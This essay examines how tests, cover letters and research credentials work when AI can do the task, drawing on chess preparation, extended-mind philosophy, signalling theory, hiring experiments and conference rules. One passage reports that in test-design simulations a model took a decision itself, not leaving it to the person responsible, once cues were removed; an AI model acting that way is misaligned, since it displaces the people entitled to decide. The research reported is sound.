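In chess, preparing with an engine can cause problems even when officials keep engines away from the board. Every classical game starts from the same position, so players can study the opening at home with an engine and memorise what it recommends. Grandmasters sometimes play their first 15 or 20 moves almost instantly. If one of them wins because an opponent played into a line that an engine had worked out, the result partly measures memory and the quality of the engine analysis. Two players can also follow a memorised line to a safe draw without finding a single move themselves.

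This is the same problem as the misleading exam result. How serious it is depends on whether a chess tournament should measure opening knowledge. Players have studied openings for centuries, and someone who understands why the engine's move is good will also know what to do when the opponent deviates, while a player who has only memorised the moves will soon have to work out her own.

Preparation with engines hasn't ruined classical chess at the highest level. Six of the 14 classical games in the 2023 world championship match had a winner, as did five of the 14 in 2024. Engines were much weaker in 2018, when Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their match and some people took this as a sign that the game was dying. In correspondence chess, where players can use engines throughout, nearly every game is now a draw. Classical chess seems to have avoided this because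 players eventually run out of preparation and have to think.

Players who want that to happen sooner can play Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996 because he thought memorised openings had taken over the game. It shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on each player's back row. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which allows 4 × 4 arrangements. The queen can go on any of the six remaining squares, and the knights can then take two of the remaining five in 10 ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so there is only one way to fill the last three squares. This gives 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

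In Chess960, players learn their starting position only shortly before the game. Someone with 480 hours to study openings could spend them all on the single starting position of classical chess, but would have only half an hour for each of the 960. She can still train with an engine as much as she likes, though she has to learn things that are useful in positions she hasn't seen.

Chess960 was long a niche interest but has become much more prominent. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) held the first official Chess960 world championship in 2019, when Wesley So beat Carlsen 13½–2½ in the final, and Hikaru Nakamura won the second in 2022. Carlsen then helped launch a series of elite tournaments under the name Freestyle Chess. In February 2026 the series' organisers and FIDE jointly held a world championship in Weissenhaus, Germany, which Carlsen won.

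All three champions were already among the world's best classical players. This suggests that classical chess mostly measured the right thing despite the memorised openings, but the evidence is weak because organisers gave many of the places to leading classical players.

Chess960 also has drawbacks. Some starting positions favour White more than others, so organisers often have opponents play the same position twice and swap colours. Players who enjoy opening theory lose that part of the game, including the months of analysis in which they come to understand a position deeply.

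Examiners can make AI preparation matter less by asking about material students haven't seen. If a history teacher announces six possible essay questions in advance, she should expect students to memorise essays, some of them written by AI. If she instead hands out an unfamiliar letter from 1848 and asks what it reveals about its author, students can still use AI to prepare, but they will have to interpret the letter themselves.

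## When should a test measure what people can do with AI?

A law firm that hires someone to translate Portuguese contracts will probably give her an AI system to use. If the firm tests applicants without one, it learns who translates best unaided, which is not how the person it hires will work. The applicant who scores highest may write excellent English but fail to notice when the AI has translated an obligation as an option.

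Work-sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job, are among the better predictors of how well people will do it, according to a review by Peh and colleagues. If people do the job with AI, the test should include AI. The case for including AI is stronger when other people depend on the outcome. A hospital that expects its radiologists to use tumour-detecting AI will want to know whether they use it well, and an exam without AI can't show that.

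The psychologist David Perkins made a similar case long before language models. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) contrasts the "person-solo", who has only what is in their head, with the "person-plus", who also has notebooks, software and colleagues. An engineer designing a bridge is a person-plus, with tables of material strengths, building regulations and a design program. But schools mostly test something close to the person-solo, with a pencil and paper. Perkins thinks this is unlike life outside school and leaves students bad at using their tools.

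He also rejects what he calls the fingertip effect, the belief that people will use a tool well as soon as they have it. Students given word processors mostly fixed spelling and made small changes of style, while experienced writers reorganised whole drafts. If people differ this much in how well they use a word processor, a test that includes one can still tell them apart.

### Is the AI part of the candidate?

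On a more radical view, taking away someone's tools can mean taking away part of their mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They hold that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it.

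Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a person's real mind, the "Naked Mind", consists of what they can take anywhere. They have some sympathy with it, but reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. Otto can usually consult his notebook, while Inga can't always rely on her brain, for example when she is asleep or drunk.

The philosopher Michael Wheeler applied this view to exams in *Thinking Beyond the Brain* (2011), arguing that if education should prepare brains to work well with technology, there are very good reasons to allow more technology in the examination hall.

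The philosopher Ken Aizawa invented a student called Otis to resist the idea that a student's tools can count as part of what the student knows. Wheeler retells the story in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*. Otis skips his chemistry classes, smuggles note cards into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, he says the cards were part of his mind, so he knew the chemistry all along. She answers that his performance didn't involve the abilities the test was meant to measure. Wheeler isn't convinced that this settles it. Otis had only just made his cards, but Wheeler thinks he might have grounds for an appeal if he had used them long enough for them to become part of his ordinary thinking.

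The tutor can grant that Otis with his cards knows chemistry and still want to find out what he can do without them, so she doesn't need to win the argument about where minds end. Similarly, a swimming coach can tie a swimmer's ankles together to watch her arms while accepting that her legs are part of her.

AI is also a poor match for Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto consults the notebook constantly, can easily get the information in it and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry as true before he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A chatbot's user hasn't already accepted its answer to a new question, and a careful user won't trust that answer automatically. So the more carefully a candidate checks her AI, the weaker her claim that it is part of her mind, even though she is the one the law firm should hire. Chalmers has suggested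 in a talk that a system like ChatGPT may work too independently to count as an extension of its user.

Even if AI extends the mind, it may do so in a way that is bad for the learner. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) accept the extended-mind view but think generative AI typically replaces the learner's own thinking, though people can also use it to complement their work, for instance by asking it to criticize a draft.

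The extended-mind argument therefore does little to show which exams should allow AI. Whether or not the AI is part of anyone's mind, the law firm has a good reason to allow it, because the firm wants to know how good the contracts will be.

### Effects with AI and effects of AI

In 1991 three educational psychologists introduced a more useful distinction. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separate effects *with* a technology, which occur while someone is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. A pianist may keep better time while a metronome is ticking, and may also keep better time afterwards because she practised with it. (The example comes from *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*.)

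AI can raise pupils' scores while they use it but reduce how much they learn, as it did for the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot. A test that allowed the chatbot would have ranked them above classmates who had learned more.

Which effect a test should measure depends on how people want to use the score. A teacher mostly cares about the effects of AI on what her pupils learn, since they are supposed to leave the course with something. During a trial lecture, a prospective student asked the philosopher Nele Van de Mosselaer whether the class would be useless in a few years, when ChatGPT could do the critical thinking. In *The AI-extended student mind* (2026), Van de Mosselaer answers that education needs some deliberate inefficiency because students develop through struggle.

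Employers care more about what people can do with AI than what they can do without it, but they usually care about both. Suppose two translators each use AI to produce an excellent translation of a contract, but only one can explain to the client why clause 7 says "may". The firm would want to know that before hiring either of them. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend first observing the work people produce with AI, then turning the AI off and checking whether they understand it.

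Even without AI, students can write working code that they don't fully understand. Peh and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which programming students answered questions about code they had submitted themselves. About a third struggled, including many whose code had passed every test.

### Are the best people without AI also the best with it?

If the people who do best alone also did best with AI, an employer could hire on unaided scores and would not need a new test. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked into this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked alone first and then with one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

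People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then compared a statistical model that gave each person a single ability with one that gave them separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. The second model was clearly better at predicting answers that weren't used to fit it. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. However, participants typically answered only three questions alone, which is very few for measuring ability. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64.

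The difference between these figures matters a good deal to an employer. If both abilities follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *ρ*, someone in the top half without AI has a chance of

½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/*π*

of being in the top half with it. This comes to 61% for a correlation of 0.34 and 72% for 0.64, compared with 50% if the abilities were unrelated. An unaided test would be some help in choosing people who will work with AI, but it would get many of them wrong.

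It is less clear what the ability to work with AI consists of. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far people's messages took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not detectably better alone. That fits the idea that working with AI is partly a social skill, though the ratings may simply reflect how well people write prompts.

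The models in this study are now old, and each question had one right answer. A current model would get nearly all such questions right, so people would have little room to show that they use it well. The study is good evidence that the two abilities can differ, but the size of the difference may not be the same when people use AI to work on a contract or a diagnosis.

### How to test people when the AI can do the task

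A test that allows AI has to include something a candidate can't do just by copying the AI's answer. Peh and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and the law firm could use most of them.

A test of what people can do with AI can use tasks on which the AI alone makes a mistake that a careful person would catch. If an applicant is translating a contract, for example, the examiner can email her halfway through to say that the client has changed the delivery date, so that a translation she copied at the start is now wrong. The examiner can also plant errors in the AI's draft and see whether she finds them. At the end, the examiner can lock her work, turn off the AI and ask her what the contract now obliges the client to do.

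Planted errors need careful scoring. Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, four of them false. Julia and Karim each correct three of the four errors, but Julia also changes two of the 16 true statements and Karim changes 12. If the firm counted only the errors they caught, it would rate them equally, and applicants would learn to be suspicious of everything. Psychologists deal with this by comparing the hit rate (the share of errors someone corrects) with the false-alarm rate (the share of true statements they wrongly change):

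*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Julia's rates are 75% and 12.5%, which gives her a *d*′ of 1.82. Karim's are both 75%, so his is 0, the same as if he had picked statements at random.

Peh and colleagues grade the work without regard to who wrote which sentence, because the recipient needs it to be right and nobody can reliably tell who wrote what. They also leave speed out of the score, because someone who sends the AI's reply without reading it will always finish first.

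### Does this work?

Between 24 and 30 October 2026, while designing their test, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations of candidates who put in as little effort as possible. Some pasted the whole task into the AI and sent back its answer. Others pasted it in pieces or passed on each new message as it arrived.

Many familiar ways of making a task harder made no difference to the model's performance. When two figures in the materials conflicted, the model caught the conflict in all ten runs. It corrected every error in a draft if it also had the source. An AI agent refused fraudulent refunds even when its instructions were weak, so the designers couldn't test how well people instruct agents by waiting for the agent to make a mistake. Small changes in wording mattered more than the designers expected. One task was meant to test whether candidates would leave a decision to the person responsible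 for it. The model mostly did so until the designers deleted two sentences that had drawn attention to the issue, after which it recommended a decision itself in seven or eight runs out of ten.

On ten of the 16 main questions, the work itself was enough to fail someone who pasted the task into the AI once and copied the reply. Five more relied entirely on follow-up questions, answered with the AI off, to catch that person. The designers had to give the last question without AI because they couldn't find a version that the copier failed. Against the strongest low-effort strategies they could construct, the work itself was enough on only three of the ten.

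In November they graded 155 answers from plain copiers on 12 questions. One reached the passing standard, on a question they have since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level, and 69 fell below it.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The designers had revised many of the questions until this particular model failed them. If the answers were spread evenly, each question got about 13, and 13 failures in a row are compatible with a true pass rate of up to 21% (at 95% confidence). The copiers used the simplest strategy rather than the best one. No real candidates took part, so nobody knows yet whether people who pass this test do better work with AI than people who fail it. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the test's results with supervisors' judgements.

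### Exams and interviews that already allow AI

Exam boards were arguing about this before chatbots. *To Google, or Not to Google, During Exams* (Palermos and Pritchard, 2015) discusses a proposal by Mark Dawe, then head of the English exam board OCR, to let pupils use Google in the national exams they take at about 16 and 18. Chris McGovern of the Campaign for Real Education called the proposal nonsense and said exams had to test what children carry in their heads. Some students in Denmark were already using the internet in exams, and *Distributed learning* (Heersmink and Knight, 2018) examines this practice.

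In 2025 Denmark's education ministry announced a trial for the following year in which some upper-secondary students could use generative AI while preparing for an oral English exam. They would still have to talk to the examiner themselves, so the exam would test whether they could discuss what they had prepared.

Software companies have gone further. In June 2025 the design software company Canva announced that it expected applicants for engineering jobs to use AI assistants in technical interviews. The assistants could solve its old questions almost immediately, so Canva switched to larger and vaguer problems, such as building a system to manage take-offs and landings at a busy airport. Meta decided in the same year to let some applicants use AI in coding interviews, partly because its engineers use AI at work and partly because applicants who used it secretly would then have less of an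 advantage.

Peh and colleagues note that commercial coding tests now allow AI assistants too, but they found no published evidence that the scores measure what employers think they measure. Employers who use these tests may well be choosing better engineers than before, but to find out, they would have to track how the people they hired perform.

An exam can allow some uses of AI and forbid others. Cambridge Assessment's *How to address cognitive offloading in assessment* gives the example of an English exam that stops rewarding pupils for memorising passages, so that they can concentrate on a text's themes. The paper suggests that AI could provide similar support by challenging a student's first ideas.

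### What happens when the model changes?

A test of working with AI may not measure the same skill from one year to the next, whereas a driving test measures much the same one. Peh and colleagues say that with each new model, designers must repeat all the copying trials, drop the questions the model can now answer and link the new scores to the old ones. Even rewording a question can change what it measures. When the researchers added six facts to one task, without changing what a person had to do, the model made its usual mistake in four in ten runs, down from nine in ten.

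Organisers can keep scores comparable for longer by giving every candidate the same fixed version of a model, but after a year or two the test measures how well people use a tool that their employers have stopped using. A certificate is more honest if it names the model and the date, and has an expiry date.

Part of a person's skill at working with AI may remain useful after the model they were tested with is replaced. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who worked well with AI on problems it could solve alone also tended to work well with it on problems it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. So people seem to have some general skill at working with a given AI. The study didn't test whether someone who was good with GPT-4o is also good with the models of late 2026.

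### What if people have nothing left to add?

If models keep improving, designers may run out of tasks where a person makes a difference. Correspondence chess has nearly reached this point, and Peh and colleagues had to give one question without AI, which is an early sign of the same problem elsewhere. Their other methods may not work for long either. An email that arrives halfway through catches people who copied the AI's first answer, but not those whose AI agent reads the inbox.

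If every applicant produces an equally good contract with AI, the test is still useful to an employer. The firm has learned that it doesn't matter much whom it hires for that task, or that it needn't hire anyone, and it can look for people who are good at something else, such as calming an angry client. But a university has to find out whether its students have learned anything, and a test with AI won't help if they have nothing to add to the AI's essay.

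### Can people check work they couldn't do themselves?

Someone who can't read Portuguese can't tell whether a translation is faithful, however good she is with AI. Peh and colleagues don't measure this kind of knowledge, and their test materials include every fact the candidate needs. Passing their test therefore wouldn't show that a translator knows Portuguese or that a nurse knows which doses are dangerous.

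Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that unaided skill remains useful with AI, though less so than without it. In one of their analyses, a given difference in unaided ability mattered about half as much when people had AI. They also analysed an earlier set of experiments in which 1,621 people made judgements, some alone and others with written advice from an AI they couldn't question. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse on average than people without it, so having a person look over the AI's answer was not enough to protect against its mistakes.

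But checking work doesn't always require the skill to do it. Anyone can confirm that a finished Sudoku is correct, and a computer can check a formal proof that the people using it could not have found. A test without AI matters most when there is no such easy way to check the work, as with the translation or a diagnosis that the hospital can't confirm until it is too late.

The law firm could test both skills in one morning. It could have applicants translate a page without AI, to check that they read Portuguese well enough, and then translate a long contract with AI. The firm should grade the first test pass/fail, since nobody will translate by hand on the job and it doesn't matter who does it best. It should rank the applicants on the contract.

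### Whose ability is it?

The hero of Wheeler's article, Calvisius Sabinus, comes from a letter by the Roman philosopher Seneca. Sabinus was very rich and had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Achilles and Ulysses. He bought slaves, had each of them learn a poet by heart, and kept them at the end of his couch during dinner to supply him with verses. Seneca writes that Sabinus thought he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. A guest urged him to take up wrestling. When Sabinus, who was thin and sickly, protested that he could barely stay alive, the guest pointed out how many healthy slaves he had.

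One fair objection to tests that allow AI is that a candidate who does well may be relying on the AI for her ability. The company that provides it can raise the price, change the product or withdraw it, and her score doesn't show what she could do then.

People often rely on tools to do things they couldn't do alone. A radiologist needs a scanner to see inside a patient, and hospitals don't hold that against her because they own one. Similarly, if a law firm pays for AI and only needs a translator for contracts, it has little reason to mind that she would be slower without it. If the firm also wants to send her to Lisbon to negotiate in person, it should find out how well she speaks Portuguese without AI.

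## What happens to credentials when polished work is cheap?

A law firm can't give every applicant a morning of translation tests, so it uses cover letters and CVs to decide whom to invite. Applicants write these at home with whatever help they like, and since late 2022 most have had access to AI that writes well.

Economists would call a good letter a signal, meaning an act or credential that takes time, effort or money and from which others infer an ability they can't see. The theory comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In Spence's model, a signal can work even if it involves no skill the job needs, as long as sending it is easier for able people than for everyone else.

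### Spence's model in numbers

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are able and worth 10 units to an employer, and the other half are worth 6. Employers compete for workers, so they pay people what they believe they are worth. If employers believe that only able people send a carefully tailored letter, sending one raises an applicant's pay by 4 units, from 6 to 10. Able applicants quickly understand what the job involves, so writing the letter takes them time and effort equivalent to only 2 units of pay, compared with 6 for the others.

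| | Gain from the letter | Cost without AI | Net gain without AI | Cost with AI | Net gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicant | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Less able applicant | 4 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Without AI, only the able applicants write letters, so the employers' belief is correct. With AI, everyone finds it worthwhile to write one. Employers soon notice that half the people sending good letters are less able, and they start to pay everyone the average, which is 8. Applicants can't stop writing, though, because an employer might assume that someone without a letter is less able and offer only 6. So everyone keeps sending letters, and employers learn nothing from them.

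AI does this much damage only when everyone has it. Suppose half of 100 applicants are able and write good letters without AI. If one of the others had AI, employers would get 51 good letters, 50 of them from able people. If everyone had it, all 100 letters would be good, and only half would come from able people. Giving everyone the same model removes one kind of unfairness, but in this case it also stops employers from using the letters to tell who is able.

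Letters can become easier to write and still identify able applicants. If AI cut the effort to 1 for able applicants and 5 for less able ones, only the able would write, and they would save some time. The signal fails when the effort for less able applicants falls below the gain of 4. An employer could then ask for more letters. If five letters took five times as much effort as one, the effort would be 2.5 for an able applicant and 5 for a less able one, so only the able would write them. But with AI, five letters take almost no more effort than one, so the employer needs a task that AI doesn't make easy.

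### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for these effects on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task.

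Before ChatGPT, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Freelancers who spent longer on an application sent more tailored letters, and a letter one standard deviation better helped as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to care about the letters, because among the freelancers they hired, each extra point on the letter went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter.

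In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote the letter at the click of a button. Letters written with it later averaged nearly 12 points, compared with about 5 before ChatGPT. From late March 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only about $15, and better letters no longer predicted five-star work. The letters' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer showed who had made an effort. Among people who used the site's tool, those who took longer sent less tailored letters. Employers also had more to read, because the average job now attracted 63 applications instead of 29.

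Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses from this by modeling the market before ChatGPT and removing the cover letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other evidence of ability, since reputation and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when freelancers could compete only on price.

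Employers hardly suffered, because a 5% fall in average wages made up for the weaker workers they hired. The total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%. The simulation probably overstates the change so far, because real employers still gave the letters some weight in 2024. Galdin and Silbert also had to infer freelancers' ability from their prices and effort, so the results depend on those estimates.

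Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that freelancers with access to an AI writing tool sent more tailored cover letters and got more callbacks, so each freelancer still had a reason to use it. As with Dan and Eva's scholarship, each applicant can gain from an aid that leaves applicants as a group no better off.

### Can help make applications more informative?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had experience in and one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew whether each writer could use ChatGPT, estimated how likely the writer was to have experience in the field.

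When writers used ChatGPT, their pitches looked better and more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9%. On the simplest measure, the average squared error, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The evaluators put the average chance that a writer was experienced at 45% with or without ChatGPT, but with it they had more trouble telling which writers were experienced. They were also willing to pay about $2 more for a background check or market research.

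An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a study of 480,948 people who had just joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. A random half got software that pointed out mistakes and clumsy phrases in the profile they were writing, which serves as a résumé on the site. According to the version published in 2025, employers hired these people 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. If good writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed by the people they hired because of the software. But their private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for the others.

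Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing helps mainly by making an applicant's real qualifications easier to see. This can be true of their software even if ChatGPT makes cover letters less informative. Their software corrected sentences that jobseekers had written about their own experience, whereas the button on Freelancer.com produced the evidence that someone had read the job post. Galdin and Silbert's results fit this explanation. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid for tailoring but showed no clear willingness to pay for general qualities such as good English and a professional tone.

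As in the mathematics contest with Ana, Ben and Chloe, AI makes stronger and weaker applicants harder to tell apart if it helps the weaker ones most, and easier to tell apart if it helps the stronger ones most.

Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped inexperienced writers more than experienced ones if they came from English-speaking countries, but the reverse was true for writers from other countries. They also found some evidence that evaluators judged this second group more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. This may be because an experienced teacher with weak English knows what a good pitch for an education company should contain, and mainly needs help expressing it.

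The résumé experiment can't show what would happen if everyone had the software. Van Inwegen and colleagues couldn't measure whether some of the extra jobs came at the expense of other applicants.

### Anthropic's take-home test

An employer who no longer trusts letters can set applicants a piece of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this since early 2024 when hiring engineers to make its software run faster. Tristan Hume describes what happened to the test in a January 2026 post, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. More than 1,000 candidates had taken it. They had four hours at home to speed up a program for a simulated computer chip, and they could use AI, as they would at work.

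By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by leaving everything to Claude. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found where it began to struggle, started a new version of the test from that point, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and had matched the best human score after two. The person who set that score had used an earlier Claude heavily.

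Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still mattered in the real job, so there should be some way for them to stand out while using AI. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared that they would always lag behind Claude and might do best to watch it work.

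Hume next tried a problem based on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. Claude solved it when given more time to think, probably because engineers elsewhere had struggled with similar problems and written about them. So he turned to puzzles that were inspired by a series of computer games and used a tiny, unusual programming language. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and his colleagues could still outperform the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work.

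The new test resembles the job much less than the old one did. Hume regrets this, but writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". This makes it hard to test people on the work they will do, because the most realistic tasks are often the most common in AI training data. In January, Hume already wondered how long the puzzles would last, and much stronger models have come out since.

### Two purposes of a research paper

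A research paper adds to what people know. It also serves as a credential, because universities hire and promote academics largely on what they have published.

Suppose Lena, a doctoral student, asks a model to prove a conjecture and publishes the proof under her own name. If the proof is correct, other mathematicians can build on it as they could if she had spent three years finding it. But a department thinking of hiring her learns little about her from the paper, since any other student with the same model might have got the same proof.

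Mathematicians can gain a theorem before they understand why it is true. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes how a computer confirmed all 17 million lines of the proof before people had worked out how the argument ran. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorem, but they still have a lot of work to do to understand why it is true.

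### What STOC asks of authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the conference's two functions as selecting the best papers and bringing researchers together to learn about new work. The organisers write that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Someone who does this can submit an excellent paper but be unable to answer basic questions about it in front of an audience.

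They also worried about the number of submissions. STOC had about 800 in each of the two previous years, and they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC has since listed 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, tripled in a year from 20,000 to 60,000.

STOC still allows authors to use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use. Each person may be an author of at most five submissions, and every submission is public and carries its authors' names. The authors must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

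A proof is just as correct if its author explains it badly, so this rule would be odd if the conference existed only to add to knowledge. But STOC also requires authors to post their papers on a public preprint server before submitting them. Anyone can therefore use the theorem even if STOC rejects the paper, and the conference can give its places to people who understand what they have proved.

The video is an imperfect check. The blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) supports it because it tests understanding and makes it more trouble to submit papers produced with a few prompts. But the post also raises the concern that reviewers will mark down people whose first language isn't English, and that the limit of five papers will hurt students whose supervisor is an author of many. Only one author has to appear, so the video for a four-author paper may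 show only that one of them understands it.

A hiring committee uses publications to judge the person who wrote them. In *How Will We Judge?*, a blog post from November 2026, Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. By Spence's reasoning, the test is a better signal than a long list of publications, because anyone can now easily produce the list, but answering an expert's questions about a proof for an hour is still much easier for someone who understands it. The cut-off date favours people who built up a record before it, since a student who started her doctorate in 2026 will have only three papers to show.

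### A survey of young mathematicians

Early-career researchers have the most to lose if papers stop working as credentials, because few have a reputation beyond their papers. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Most answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

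According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI in their research didn't like using it, but over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which isn't a trivial cost on a student's stipend. DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If that is right, these mathematicians are in an arms race that can leave everyone worse off.

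The blogger Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, called the survey answers "what a dying field looks like". The survey doesn't support a claim that strong. It began in one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many people who say they might leave will stay. We also can't tell from the 70% figure whether people fear for their job prospects or for the pleasure of solving problems themselves. More than three quarters said the pace of AI had sapped their motivation to do research, which suggests that better hiring rules wouldn't be enough to keep all of them.

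### Were the old credentials worth keeping?

Some people won't miss the cover letter, because a polished one may show only that the applicant could pay a coach, had parents who knew how such letters should sound, or was willing to sound like everyone else. AI gives the same polish to applicants without these advantages. If cover letters measured money and conformity, we may be better off without them.

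Spence's model gives this view some support. Before AI, the able half of the applicants each spent 2 units of time on letters, an average of 1 per applicant. With AI, everyone writes a letter, but the average falls to 0.75. If everyone gets a job and does the same work as before, the only loss is the able applicants' higher pay, and people save some time. The loss is greater when it matters who gets which job. If a hospital can't tell candidates apart and hires a worse surgeon, it may be able to pay her less, but her patients still get worse care.

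The evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had little accuracy to lose, because they struggled to identify experienced writers even without ChatGPT. Across all the pitches, they gave experienced writers an average chance of about 47% of being experienced, and inexperienced writers about 43%. Without ChatGPT, their average squared error was 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

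But some of the old signals did work. The letters on Freelancer.com had predicted better than chance who would do a good job, even though most people wrote them in under two minutes. Anthropic's take-home test was especially useful for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the company's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Hume writes that the company could hire them with confidence because of their scores.

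Candidates like these may suffer most if employers stop trusting submitted work and go back to judging people by their record. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) analyses an employer who can see applicants' credentials and work history, but must infer everything else from materials that some people can polish much more easily than others. As these differences between applicants grow, any socially optimal hiring method selects almost the same people as one based only on the visible record. That record can include a degree from a famous university, which can depend on money and coaching at least as much as a letter does.

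Academic conferences may be moving in the same direction. ICLR now lets established authors submit up to 20 papers each, but allows only one from anybody who has never published at a major conference in the field. This will keep out a lot of careless work, but it will also stop a newcomer with two good ideas from submitting both.

Employers can ask for an interview instead, but that burdens applicants too. *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial by Hardy and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Some had to record an interview for an AI to evaluate, which cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants were among the most likely to give up.

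## What should organisers do when a ban cannot be fully enforced?

Universities and employers that no longer trust polished applications can tell applicants not to use AI. An American master's programme in public policy has banned it since 2023 and requires applicants to sign a statement that they have complied. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran nearly 7,500 of the programme's applications through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that seemed to be mostly AI-written. The admissions office had not screened the essays or systematically tried to punish applicants who broke the rule.

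Officials who ban drugs in sport have had this problem for decades, and a few philosophers have concluded that they should lift the ban.

### The case against a doping ban

Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton made the best-known version of the argument in 2004, when they compared EPO with altitude tents. Two years later, Savulescu and Foddy set it out step by step for a British parliamentary committee in *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancement in Sport*.

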